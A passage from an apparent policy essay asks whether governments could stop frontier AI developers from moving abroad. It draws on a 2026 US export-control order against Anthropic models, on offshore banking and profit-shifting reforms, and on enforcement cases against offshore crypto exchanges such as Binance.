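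Anthropic described the settlement when the controls ended. It said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. It promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

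The government imposed something close to a peak sanction in the enforcement pyramid on two products and withdrew it once the company cooperated. The threat may have affected other developers too. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not want such controls to become the norm, but that complying was the best way to widen access in the following weeks. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect a request to work better just after a rival had lost its newest product overnight, although OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree.

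### Was it lawful?

No court has ruled on the June order. Legion, an American legal software company that employs Canadian engineers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Legion called the harm of losing Fable "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, 7 July 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

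The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, and that in 2016 the department said potential access to technology was not by itself a "release". In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

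The government could answer that foreign companies learn from a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the replies, a process called distillation. According to the essay, this argument is unconvincing because the regulations exclude compiled software from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct its source code.

These doubts matter less for relocation. A developer that copied its weights to a foreign data centre would be sending the technology itself abroad, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest case for export controls. The June order therefore relied on a broader reading of the law than an order against a departing developer would need. Yet Anthropic obeyed it within hours while publicly disagreeing with it, and a company planning to leave would have to expect a similar letter.

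The order is still only indirect evidence for Woodruff's view, because keeping foreigners from using a product is a different task from keeping a company in the country for years. The order also lasted only 18 days, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Officials might hesitate to freeze a developer's assets for the same reason.

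Courts may also limit how far a president can go in punishing a developer. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision earlier in the year to label it a "supply chain risk", and on 27 August the federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the decision was unlawful retaliation. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that Lin found the government could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic mainly for criticising its views. But Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court in Washington later sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, accepting its national security reasons. Neither case concerned export controls, but together they suggest that a developer could challenge a vindictive order, though it might lose, or win only months after the damage was done.

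### Austria's invitation

The shutdown led one European government to propose that Anthropic move. In late June, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. According to Telegraph India, he proposed that Europe look into the "strategic establishment" of Anthropic in the EU, and suggested attracting the company with capital, a large market and dependable laws. He did not say how this could happen and acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible.

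The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* read the letter as a proposal to move Anthropic's headquarters and called the idea unrealistic. It described the company as deeply patriotic and predicted that President Trump would retaliate if it tried to move. A more basic problem, on Woodruff's argument, is that Europe could offer Anthropic money and a legal home but could not release the company's American chips or protect its executives from prosecution in the United States.

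Anthropic did not immediately comment, and no move has followed. The American government lifted the controls two days after the letter became public, which removed the most urgent reason for it. Pröll later turned to building up Europe's own resources. In a November speech, on the day of Anthropic's record stock-market listing, he proposed a "European Community for Computing Power" in which countries would pool some of their capacity, as News.at's *Pröll will Umgang mit KI in die Verfassung schreiben* reported.

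### A power that other regulators cannot use

Export controls and IEEPA are powers of the federal executive, meant to protect national security and foreign policy, so a state regulator can't use them. If California threatened to shut down a developer, the company could move to Texas without exporting anything. California would need the president to stop it from moving abroad. A federal AI safety agency would have the same problem unless Congress gave it powers of its own. A president who disliked the agency's rules might keep the developer in the country and do nothing to make it comply.

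Foreign regulators gain nothing from these powers and can be harmed by them. European officials had no say in the June order, although European customers lost access to the models along with everyone else. The European Commission could only examine the consequences and ask that such measures not discriminate against partners, as News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026) reported. The EU could not use American export controls to make a developer follow European rules.

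Using these powers harshly has drawbacks even for the president. After the June order, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at American developers would return to China and that investors would ask whether these companies were safe investments. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported his comments within hours of the shutdown, so they were a guess about what people would do. But his reasoning fits Woodruff's own account, in which abuse of government power is one reason a developer might want to leave.

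The government can hold an established developer through what the developer already has in the country. It has much less hold over a researcher who has not yet accepted a job in San Francisco, or a founder who has not yet decided where to incorporate. If they come to think companies can't leave the United States, some may start elsewhere.

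## What offshore finance shows about moving out of reach

A developer leaving the United States would need to take chips and staff with it, which is largely why Woodruff thinks a president could stop it. Banks and multinationals often have much less to move. Since the 1950s they have shifted deposits, investments and profits abroad by recording them in another country, while the owners, factories and customers stayed put. Governments have tried several ways to bring this activity back within reach, with very different results.

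### Dollars in London

A Eurodollar, which has nothing to do with the euro, is a dollar deposit at a bank outside the United States. The market for these deposits grew up in London in the 1950s, when American rules capped the interest banks could pay and made them keep part of each deposit in reserve, where it earned nothing. The Bank of England did not apply comparable rules to London banks' dollar business with foreigners.

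Suppose a bank takes a deposit of $100 and can lend at 6 per cent. If it has to keep $10 in reserve, it earns $5.40 a year. In London it can lend the whole $100, earn $6 and offer the depositor some of the extra 60 cents. American banks opened London branches to do this. Neither the depositor nor the borrower had to move any part of its business.

The dollars never entirely left the United States, because large dollar payments between foreign banks generally settled through accounts at American banks. Washington could have used that leverage more aggressively. Instead, in 1981, the Federal Reserve let banks in the United States take foreigners' deposits without the reserve requirement and interest cap that had driven the business abroad, and some of it returned.

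### Bank secrecy

Offshore accounts often attracted households because the tax authorities at home would not find out about them. French banks automatically report their customers' investment income to the French authorities, but Swiss banks did not, so France had to rely on taxpayers to declare what they earned there.

*The missing wealth of nations* (Zucman, 2012) describes how a French tax evader would open a Swiss account and use it to buy shares in a Luxembourg investment fund. Luxembourg did not tax dividends its funds paid abroad, and the Swiss bank told France nothing. A Swiss fund would have been useless to her, because Switzerland withheld 35 per cent of income from Swiss companies unless the owner declared it at home. The Luxembourg fund could invest anywhere in the world, so her money was in Switzerland only on paper.

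Zucman estimated how much wealth households had hidden like this by comparing the assets and liabilities that countries record. If a French resident owns American shares through a Swiss bank, American statisticians record that a foreigner owns them. Swiss statisticians correctly leave them out, because they don't belong to a Swiss resident. French statisticians should count them but don't know about them. The shares are therefore recorded as a liability of the United States but not as any country's asset. Because of holdings like these, the world's recorded liabilities exceed its recorded assets, and Zucman based his estimate on this gap.

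He concluded that households kept about 8 per cent of their financial wealth in tax havens and that official statistics missed three-quarters of this offshore wealth. His method is indirect, and he accepts that flaws in the data leave a margin of error. But Switzerland publishes how much foreigners keep in its banks, and that alone came to more than $2 trillion at the end of 2008.

### Profits and licence fees

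Companies can move profits in a similar way, often legally. Suppose the French subsidiary of a software group sells €100 million of software a year to French customers and spends €60 million on staff and other costs. The group then transfers the software rights to another subsidiary in a haven with no corporate tax, and the French subsidiary starts paying the haven subsidiary €35 million a year for a licence.

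| € million a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| French sales | 100 | 100 |
| French costs | 60 | 60 |
| Licence fee to the haven | 0 | 35 |
| Profit in France | 40 | 5 |
| French tax at 25 per cent | 10 | 1.25 |
| Profit in the haven, untaxed | 0 | 35 |

The group saves €8.75 million a year, although its engineers, software and customers stay the same. French officials can challenge the fee, because related companies are supposed to charge each other what unrelated companies would. But nobody else licenses this software, so there may be no market price for comparison. French officials can also tax the original transfer of the rights, which gives the group a reason to transfer them early, before anyone knows how much the software will be worth.

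*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimates how much profit multinationals shift to tax havens by comparing firms' profits with the wages they pay. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned firms reported $8 of profit for every dollar of wages, while local firms reported about 68 cents. Across all havens, the figures were $2.77 and 34 cents. The economists assumed that without profit shifting, foreign firms in a haven would be only as profitable as local ones, so they counted the excess as shifted. It came to $616 billion, or 36 per cent of the profit multinationals earned outside their home countries that year.

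The assumption is debatable because foreign firms may be larger or more productive than local ones. Allowing for such differences and for doubts about the data gives a range of 22 to 43 per cent. A separate calculation, based on the unusually large payments havens receive for things like intellectual property, produced a similar total of $646 billion.

The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objected that an early version of the study, which put the share at about 40 per cent, confused ordinary tax competition between developed countries with evasion. It compared this to treating rich New Yorkers who move to Florida like people who shelter income in the Cayman Islands. Much profit shifting is indeed lawful, but the comparison with Florida is less convincing, because a New Yorker who moves there has to live there. In 2014, only 8 per cent of the research staff at American multinationals'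 foreign affiliates worked in havens, so most of the research had not moved with the profits.

Governments have also competed for these profits by cutting tax rates, which has benefited even the companies that stayed at home. Tørsløv and colleagues note that the average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 49 per cent in 1985 to 24 per cent in 2018, partly because of this competition.

### Treaties that sent deposits elsewhere

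In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 countries threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tested that claim with confidential data on bank deposits in 13 havens. They could see, for example, how much French residents kept in Swiss banks in each quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. They compared deposits covered by a new treaty with deposits that were not.

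A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11 per cent. Perhaps half the money belonged to companies with nothing to fear from the treaties, so tax evaders' deposits probably fell by nearer 22 per cent. But little of the withdrawn money went home. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 per cent in havens that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that did. Deposits grew by 60 per cent in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15 per cent in Guernsey, which signed 19. Total deposits across all havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion.

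To check whether something else, such as the financial crisis, had caused these movements, Johannesen and Zucman looked at deposits between banks, which the treaties did not affect, and found no similar pattern. They also describe secret recordings of a wealth manager advising one of France's richest people about $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts. After France and Switzerland agreed to share information, the manager suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had a similar agreement with France.

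The treaties were weak even where they applied. A government had to name the taxpayer it suspected and explain why, which is difficult when the bank account is secret. The United States made only 894 requests under its treaties between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Havens could also reach the target of 12 treaties by signing them with each other, and almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens.

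Johannesen and Zucman found no sign in Switzerland that evaders had begun paying tax while leaving their money offshore. Residents of countries with a treaty did not start declaring more of their interest than other Europeans. Worldwide, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which sets many international tax standards, counted almost €14 billion in extra tax from 2009 to 2011. Johannesen and Zucman calculate that this would mean owners had disclosed about $350 billion, while households probably kept about $6 trillion in havens.

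A tax haven that refuses to cooperate gains customers from those that do, and it stands to gain more as more havens cooperate. Johannesen and Zucman therefore favoured a single agreement covering all havens over a series of separate treaties.

### The American withholding tax

The United States acted without waiting for such an agreement. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, requires foreign banks to identify their American customers and report their accounts. A bank that refuses pays a 30 per cent tax on certain payments from the United States, including dividends and interest on American securities. The payer withholds the tax before the money leaves the country, so American officials do not need a foreign court to collect it.

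Suppose a Swiss bank holds $1 billion of American shares and bonds that pay 4 per cent a year, or $40 million. Refusing to report Americans' accounts would cost the bank and its clients $12 million a year in tax. If the bank earns $2 million a year from Americans with hidden accounts, protecting them is not worthwhile. It could escape the tax by selling all its American securities, but that would shut its other clients out of the world's largest capital market. In the earlier model's terms, the bank's exit cost is far higher than its cost of complying.

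Secrecy laws in their own countries barred many foreign banks from handing over the data. Their governments solved this by making agreements with the United States, and in many cases banks now report to their own government, which passes the information on. Some banks turned American customers away.

Other governments wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. In 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard, under which banks report foreign customers' balances and income every year without waiting for a request. The first exchanges began in 2017, and the main havens, including Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong, joined. This addressed two weaknesses of the 2009 treaties, because tax authorities no longer had to suspect someone before getting information, and evaders had fewer places to hide money.

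*Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) brings together the later evidence. Before these reforms, owners failed to report an estimated 90 to 95 per cent of offshore wealth. A 2023 study by Boas, Johannesen, Kreiner and colleagues found that only 17 per cent of Danes' foreign financial wealth was still hidden. The difference is very large, although the two figures are not directly comparable, because Denmark is one country and may be better than most at using the data.

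The money mostly stayed abroad. Faye and colleagues estimate that households had about $13 trillion offshore in 2023, roughly 10 per cent of world GDP, which is about the same share as in 2001. They infer that tax evasion can't be the main reason people keep money offshore today. Some people want investment services they can't get at home, while others are hiding assets from a spouse or avoiding sanctions. For a tax authority, though, finding the account matters more than bringing the money home.

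Some money has moved to the United States, the largest remaining gap in reporting. It never joined the Common Reporting Standard and gives other governments less information than it demands from their banks. Research by Casi, Spengel and Stage, which Faye and colleagues cite, suggests that depositors shifted money there from havens that had joined. Faye and colleagues estimate that the American share of offshore wealth grew from 2 per cent in 2001 to 10 per cent in 2023, while Switzerland's fell from almost half before the financial crisis to 22 per cent. Their figures for countries other than Switzerland are rough, because they assume that people divide their shares and bonds among havens in the same proportions as their bank deposits.

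### The global minimum tax

Automatic exchange does little about a licence fee, because the tax authorities already know about it. More than 130 countries therefore agreed in 2021 on a 15 per cent minimum tax for large multinationals. In the example above, the group would now owe €5.25 million in tax on the €35 million in the haven, leaving aside some allowances. Its saving would fall from €8.75 million to €3.5 million.

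The design also deals with havens that refuse to take part. A haven can collect the extra tax through a domestic minimum tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule". A haven that stays out therefore gives up revenue to another government without protecting the company, whereas staying out of the 2009 treaties had brought it new customers.

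The United States accepted the idea but, as the law firm Fenwick notes, never passed legislation following the OECD's model. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule to American companies. They dropped the plan after the G7 countries agreed that June to exempt American companies. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the justification was that existing American law already taxed these companies' domestic and foreign profits sufficiently.

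On 5 January 2026, the wider group of countries behind the minimum tax accepted the exemption. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) explains that it frees groups with an American parent company from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, for financial years starting in 2026 or later. Other countries could qualify for it, but the accounting network RSM reported that only the United States did at the time. Governments that already had the minimum tax in domestic law committed to adopting the exemption, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026).

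The law firm Weil points out that the deal leaves domestic minimum taxes in place, so American companies still have to pay 15 per cent in a haven that has one. But if the haven repealed that tax, no third country could collect the money, and only the United States' own rules would apply. The deal therefore gives a haven hoping to attract American profits more reason to repeal its tax.

In *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, a briefing for an American group that campaigns for financial transparency, Milin and Georges consider the compromise better than abandoning the minimum tax. But it exempts American multinationals, which used havens most. Tørsløv and colleagues found that these companies shifted more than half of their foreign profits to havens in 2015, compared with about a quarter for other multinationals.

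The United States used access to its financial market to make foreign banks obey a US law, FATCA. In the dispute over the minimum tax, it threatened to tax foreign investors, which helped it stop other countries from applying their laws to US companies.

### What an AI developer could move on paper

An AI developer could use the licence-fee arrangement almost unchanged. Tørsløv and colleagues include algorithms among the assets that multinationals move to low-tax countries, and a developer could assign the rights to its model weights to a subsidiary in a haven. The subsidiary could then sign the contracts with customers and collect the revenue. Crypto exchanges have set up companies in some of the same havens.

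Transferring the rights to a model to a company in Bermuda would reduce the developer's tax bill, and it could make fines harder to collect if the local company had few assets of its own. It would do much less to weaken a safety rule. Tax depends heavily on which company owns an asset, and lawyers can change that quickly. A rule about training applies to what engineers do with chips in a particular building, which an inspector can still visit after the rights have been transferred. Lawmakers could accidentally lose this advantage if they wrote a rule that applied only to the company that legally owns the model.

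Renting computing power abroad is closer to what banks did in the Eurodollar market. A developer can run its training in another country while its researchers stay in San Francisco, much as an American bank could book a loan in London. But the developer needs a very large number of chips in that country, whereas the bank needed only an entry in its accounts.

The treaty study suggests that if only some governments supervised large training runs, developers would move at least some of the work to countries that didn't. This worry is behind proposals for coordinated oversight of computing power. The effect might be smaller than in banking because few countries have enough chips and electricity, while almost any haven can accept a deposit. But incomplete coverage could also do more damage. A tax authority that finds 83 per cent of its residents' foreign wealth can still tax that share, but a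 rule meant to keep anyone from releasing a dangerous model could fail because of one developer outside it. Regulators at least know who the frontier developers are, whereas tax authorities had to search for thousands of secret account holders.

To copy FATCA, a government would need to be able to withhold, without foreign help, something that a developer abroad could not replace. The obvious candidates are chips, cloud computing and access to customers. The government would also need a penalty it was willing to use. The 30 per cent tax was expensive for a bank that refused to report, but it did not shut the bank down, and the United States could apply the tax to one bank without disrupting the rest of the market. Cutting a major AI developer off from its chips or customers would be much harsher, and would also hurt the businesses that rely on its models.

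## What offshore crypto exchanges show

A crypto exchange is a platform where customers trade bitcoin and other digital tokens, and it earns a fee on each trade. Several of the largest exchanges registered in places with light regulation and served American customers over the internet without the licences American law required. They resemble AI developers more closely than offshore account holders do, because they were young technology companies that could serve customers in a country without having an office there.

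American crypto entrepreneurs warned, as OpenAI later did, that aggressive regulation would push companies abroad. Schwartz (2023), in *As the crypto industry warns of offshoring, Binance represents the worst-case scenario*, called this rhetoric tired and noted that bankers had used it for years. He wrote this two days after an American regulator sued Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, which had been offshore from the beginning.

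### A company without a headquarters

Changpeng Zhao, a Canadian citizen, launched Binance in July 2017. According to the writer Molly White, Binance relocated to Japan when China cracked down on the crypto industry that September, then moved to Malta after Japanese regulators warned it in 2018 about operating without a licence. In February 2020, after a news report called Binance a Maltese company, Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, said in its *Public Statement* (2020) that Binance was not authorised to run a crypto business there and was not under its supervision. The Block's *Binance is 'not authorised' to operate in Malta* (2020) reported Zhao's reply that Binance did not have its headquarters in Malta or operate there, and never had.

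After that, Binance claimed to have no headquarters. *Memorandum 68* (2023), a filing in a later American court case, quotes Zhao as saying, "Wherever I sit is going to be the Binance office." In November 2023, the company still declined to say where its main exchange was located, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CEO of world's largest crypto exchange pleads guilty* (2023).

Binance had many legal entities. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), it used a "maze" of companies to hide who controlled the platform and where it was. A Cayman Islands company held its trademarks and domain names. One Irish holding company had owned at least 24 other companies, and another had owned at least 43. Binance accepted the order as part of a settlement, without admitting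 or denying most of the findings.

The moves do not seem to have held Binance back. By 2021, it handled roughly half of all ordinary trading on centralised crypto exchanges.

### Pretending to leave

For about two years, Binance did nothing to keep Americans off its platform. In June 2019 it changed its terms of use to exclude them, and that September it launched Binance.US, a smaller exchange that registered with the American authorities. But according to monthly reports to Zhao, Americans still made up 19.9 per cent of the main platform's customers in January 2020 and 17.8 per cent that June.

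In the earlier model, a firm complies, absorbs the sanction or leaves. Binance announced that it was leaving the American market but stayed, so it kept its sales there while appearing to give regulators no reason to pursue it.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023) gives the fullest account of how Binance kept American customers. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces the law against money laundering, found that when someone visited from an American internet address, Binance only asked them to confirm that they were not American. Staff did more to keep large trading firms, which brought in at least two-thirds of trading revenue in 2019. They privately asked American firms for new paperwork in the name of an offshore company, or encouraged them to use a VPN, software that makes a user appear to be in another country. One American customer accounted for 12 per cent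 of all trading on Binance in October 2020. Late that year, a manager told an employee to change the country code for American users in the company's database from "U.S." to "UNKWN".

In August 2019, Binance also falsely told a state regulator that it blocked American internet addresses. The year before, its senior managers had received a presentation proposing an American company that would draw attention and pay nominal fines so that regulators would leave the main exchange alone. Management sent the presentation's author a message rejecting the idea, but FinCEN concluded that Binance.US served much the same purpose.

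Messages between two Binance employees show how little enforcement against a competitor achieved. In October 2020, American authorities charged BitMEX, another offshore exchange. That month, a colleague asked Binance's compliance chief to exempt a big American client from identity checks. He replied that the BitMEX case had made management more cautious about American connections, but he approved the exemption the same day.

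### The guilty plea

American law treats a foreign company as a domestic "money services business" if it does a substantial part of its business in the United States. Binance had served more than a million American users and employed over 100 people there. It therefore had to register with FinCEN, run a programme to prevent money laundering and report suspicious transactions, but it never registered or filed any reports.

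In November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to three charges: conspiracy, running an unlicensed money transmitting business, and breaking sanctions on Iran under IEEPA, the law that Woodruff thinks a president could use to stop an AI developer from leaving. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, the total penalty was $4,316,126,163. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Government's Memorandum Regarding Plea Proceedings* (2023) breaks it down:

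| Part of the penalty | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $1,805,475,575 |
| Forfeiture of fees from trades involving American users | $1,612,031,763 |
| Forfeiture for trades between Americans and people in Iran | $898,618,825 |

Other agencies also announced large penalties, including $3.4 billion from FinCEN. *Federal Court Enters Order Against Binance and Former CEO, Zhao* (CFTC, 2023) lists $2.7 billion for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. These figures overlap because each agency gave credit for money paid to the others.

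FinCEN could fine Binance up to $9,966 a day for failing to register, or about $20 million for the whole period. For lacking a proper anti-money-laundering programme, it could fine Binance up to $67,544 a day, or about $143 million. Either would have been a small expense for Binance. But the law also allows a penalty of at least $67,544 for each suspicious transaction that a company deliberately fails to report, and FinCEN had identified hundreds of thousands of them. Unlike a daily fine, a penalty that rises with the number of violations can keep pace with a fast-growing company.

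Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. He resigned as chief executive, and Binance agreed to keep him out of its management until three years after a monitor's appointment. He agreed to pay the CFTC $150 million and later spent four months in prison. Binance's former compliance chief had to pay $1.5 million, according to Courthouse News.

The authorities let Binance stay open but made it remove its remaining American customers and accept two outside monitors, one reporting to the Justice Department for three years and the other to FinCEN for five. FinCEN's terms include an annual search for Americans among the exchange's 35 most lucrative customers. This let American officials monitor from the inside a company that had refused to say where it was based. Customers elsewhere could keep trading, and a month after the plea Binance was still handling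 about $15 billion of trades a day.

### What the delay was worth

Binance missed its January 2018 deadline to register and pleaded guilty almost six years later. In that time it became far larger than any competitor. In a September 2019 chat quoted in The Record, Zhao said it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission" and acknowledged that Binance would have been smaller if it had blocked Americans from the first day.

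Simple arithmetic suggests that he had a point. Suppose Binance had known from the outset that it would collect $1.6 billion in fees from American users and pay $4.3 billion if the authorities caught it. Breaking the law would have been profitable, on average, as long as it put the chance of punishment below about 37 per cent. This overstates the payoff by counting the fees as pure profit and ignoring Zhao's prison term. But it also leaves out the most valuable gain, which was that the large American firms drew in customers from everywhere else, because traders prefer an exchange where many others are already trading. FinCEN found that Binance's conduct had given it an unfair advantage over companies that spent money on compliance, and that Binance was doing about five times the daily trading of its nearest rival.

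The settlement took back the fees but not the market position.

### The pardon and the monitors

In June 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC 2023) separately brought 13 charges against Binance companies and Zhao, including operating unregistered exchanges. It dropped the case for good in May 2025, after President Trump returned to office and the agency's leadership changed. Trump pardoned Zhao that October.

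Binance's legal position abroad also improved. In December 2025, the regulator of Abu Dhabi's financial centre licensed three Binance companies, which took over running the main platform in January 2026. The exchange now has a legal base and a supervisor in the United Arab Emirates, where Zhao was living when he pleaded guilty.

The pardon did not cancel Binance's own agreement with the United States, but the monitoring has been contentious. *Justice department probes Iran's use of Binance to evade sanctions*, a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, reported that Binance employees had traced $1.7 billion from Chinese clients to digital wallets that Iran used to finance armed groups. Binance suspended those employees in November 2025. It also asked the Treasury to remove its monitor, who is due to stay until 2029, and reportedly blocked many of the monitor's requests.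 Binance denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said that only $24 million had reached wallets linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In April 2026, PYMNTS's *Binance Sees Wave of Senior Compliance Staff Departures* relayed a report that the chief compliance officer also wanted to leave, though Binance said he had no exit date.

In October 2026, the head of the Justice Department's criminal division said that officials were reviewing whether Binance had kept to the 2023 agreement, but he did not accuse it of a breach. A breach could let prosecutors revive the original charges and seek billions of dollars more, according to The Straits Times' *US Justice Department scrutinises Binance compliance with 2023 settlement deal*. The guilty plea therefore still gives the government leverage that a simple fine would not have. The strength of that leverage depends on whether Binance believes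 the present administration would use it.

### BitMEX, OKX and KuCoin

Prosecutors brought similar cases against three other exchanges, all of them run through companies registered in Seychelles.

| Exchange | Place of registration | From first US customers to first sanction | Main US penalties | Individuals charged | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | Cayman Islands, Ireland and others | About 6 years | $4.3 billion | The founder, who pleaded guilty | Trump pardoned the founder in 2025 |
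| BitMEX | Seychelles | About 7 years | $100 million in 2021 and $100 million in 2025 | Three founders and an employee, who pleaded guilty | Trump pardoned all four and the company in 2025 |
| OKX | Seychelles | About 7 years | $505 million | None at the time of the plea | It opened an American exchange in 2025 |
| KuCoin | Seychelles | About 7 years | $297 million | Two founders, who made deals to avoid trial | It agreed to leave the US for at least two years, and the founders gave up their roles |

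OKX had officially barred Americans since 2017, much as Binance later did. But OKX staff helped some Americans get onto the exchange, and one employee advised a customer to name another country and make up an identity number.

The delays are very similar, but the list includes only four exchanges that prosecutors chose to pursue and managed to punish. It leaves out companies that obeyed the law from the start and any that broke it without consequences, so it can't show how often evasion succeeds. It does show that registering in Seychelles gave no legal protection to a company with American customers, although the delay before punishment partly made up for that.

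### FTX and the Bahamas

A country that attracts a company with friendlier rules also takes on the job of supervising it. FTX, once one of Binance's main rivals, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, soon after the country passed a law for digital-asset businesses. The Bahamian securities regulator registered FTX's local subsidiary.

FTX secretly passed customers' deposits to a trading firm owned by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The Los Angeles Times put the misappropriated sum at several billion dollars. The Bahamian regulator froze the assets of FTX's subsidiary in November 2022, when customers were already struggling to withdraw their money and the exchange was about to go bankrupt. An American jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

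Investors and officials in larger countries also missed the fraud, so a small country's leniency was not the only cause. But rules did make a difference. Japan required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, and customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary could withdraw their money again by February 2023, while those of the main exchange waited much longer. The Bahamas had a law and a regulator, yet neither revealed where the deposits were going. A country that hosted a relocated AI developer would need people able to check the company's claims about its models, and it might have few who did not already work for the company.

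### Why the United States could reach them

China, Japan and Malta objected to Binance before the United States punished it, and for the most part the company went elsewhere. American officials had several advantages that those governments lacked.

The American customers mattered most. Zhao told senior managers in 2019 that the American market represented 20 to 30 per cent of potential revenue, according to *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks Announcing Binance and CEO Guilty*. Those customers brought Binance under American law, and their business was too valuable to give up. A firm willing to do without them could have stayed outside most of these rules.

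An exchange can do without an office more easily than without banks, and Binance's dollar business gave the government another way to act against it. Until 2023, Binance and an American partner offered users a stablecoin, a token meant to keep the value of one dollar. More than $23 billion of it was in circulation in November 2022. A few months later, New York's financial regulator ordered the partner to stop issuing it, which required no power over Binance itself. One of Zhao's trading companies also settled dollar payments through an account at an American financial institution.

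Criminal charges put pressure on executives personally, which complex corporate structures could not shield them from. The Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried at the request of the United States and extradited him. Zhao was harder to reach because he lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle and pleaded guilty in person. His reasons are not public, but the alternative was to spend years avoiding any country that might extradite him while his company remained under prosecution. Someone with less money or less desire to travel might have chosen differently.

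These companies also wanted to operate legally. A settlement let Binance deal with banks, regulators and large investors that would avoid a company facing criminal charges. OKX opened its American exchange within two months of pleading guilty. Binance returned to Japan by buying a licensed exchange there in 2022, four years after the regulator's warning. Exchanges seem to want access to legal markets more as they grow, so a regulator may have less leverage over a new exchange than over an established one, although a company gains most from breaking the rules in its early years.

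### How far the comparison goes

A frontier developer would find it harder to move between countries as Binance did. An exchange needs software, rented servers and access to money, so it can change countries in weeks. Bitcoin miners had to take their machines with them when China banned mining in 2021, but even they did not need the advanced chips that a frontier developer does. The developer's suppliers would probably know where those chips were.

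Selling access to a finished model is more like running an exchange. A developer could announce that it had left a market but continue to serve its best customers there through foreign subsidiaries or resellers. The regulator would then have to find out who was using the model, and Binance's record suggests that it should not rely on the developer's own account. This might be harder in one respect than investigating an exchange, because many crypto transactions leave a permanent public record, whereas a developer could delete its logs.

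AI could also cause harm that is harder to repair. FTX's customers lost money, and its bankruptcy eventually repaid most of them the dollar value of their accounts, though not what their tokens would have been worth by then. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, criminals used Binance to move the proceeds of ransomware, which no fine can undo. But most of the law that Binance broke is about money, and a government can take money back after six years. If a developer released a model that helped someone build a biological weapon, or if thieves copied its weights, a guilty plea six years later would not repair the damage. An AI regulator would need to be able to stop the conduct while it was happening, which the American authorities did not manage with any of these exchanges.

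Prosecutors could also rely on laws much older than the crypto industry. Banks and money transmitters already had a duty to prevent money laundering, and executives who deliberately ignored it could go to prison. An AI executive living abroad would have little reason to fear traveling to the United States unless Congress had made the conduct in question a crime. Even then, the pardons for Zhao and BitMEX's founders might lead the executive to expect a pardon after the next change of government.

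## Moving the legal seat and the staff

Binance stayed within reach of American law because it wanted American customers. Manus, an AI company founded in China, gave up its Chinese customers and moved to Singapore in 2025, but the Chinese government still made it undo its sale to Meta. The same year, OpenAI's leaders reportedly discussed moving the company out of California while the state's attorney general was deciding whether to oppose its restructuring.

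Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research or building a website with little human supervision. Its researchers used American AI technology, according to Semafor's *Meta to buy startup Manus* (2025). Manus is not a frontier developer and had far less equipment to move than one would, so if relocating could put any AI company beyond the reach of enforcement, it should have worked for Manus.

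### How Manus left China

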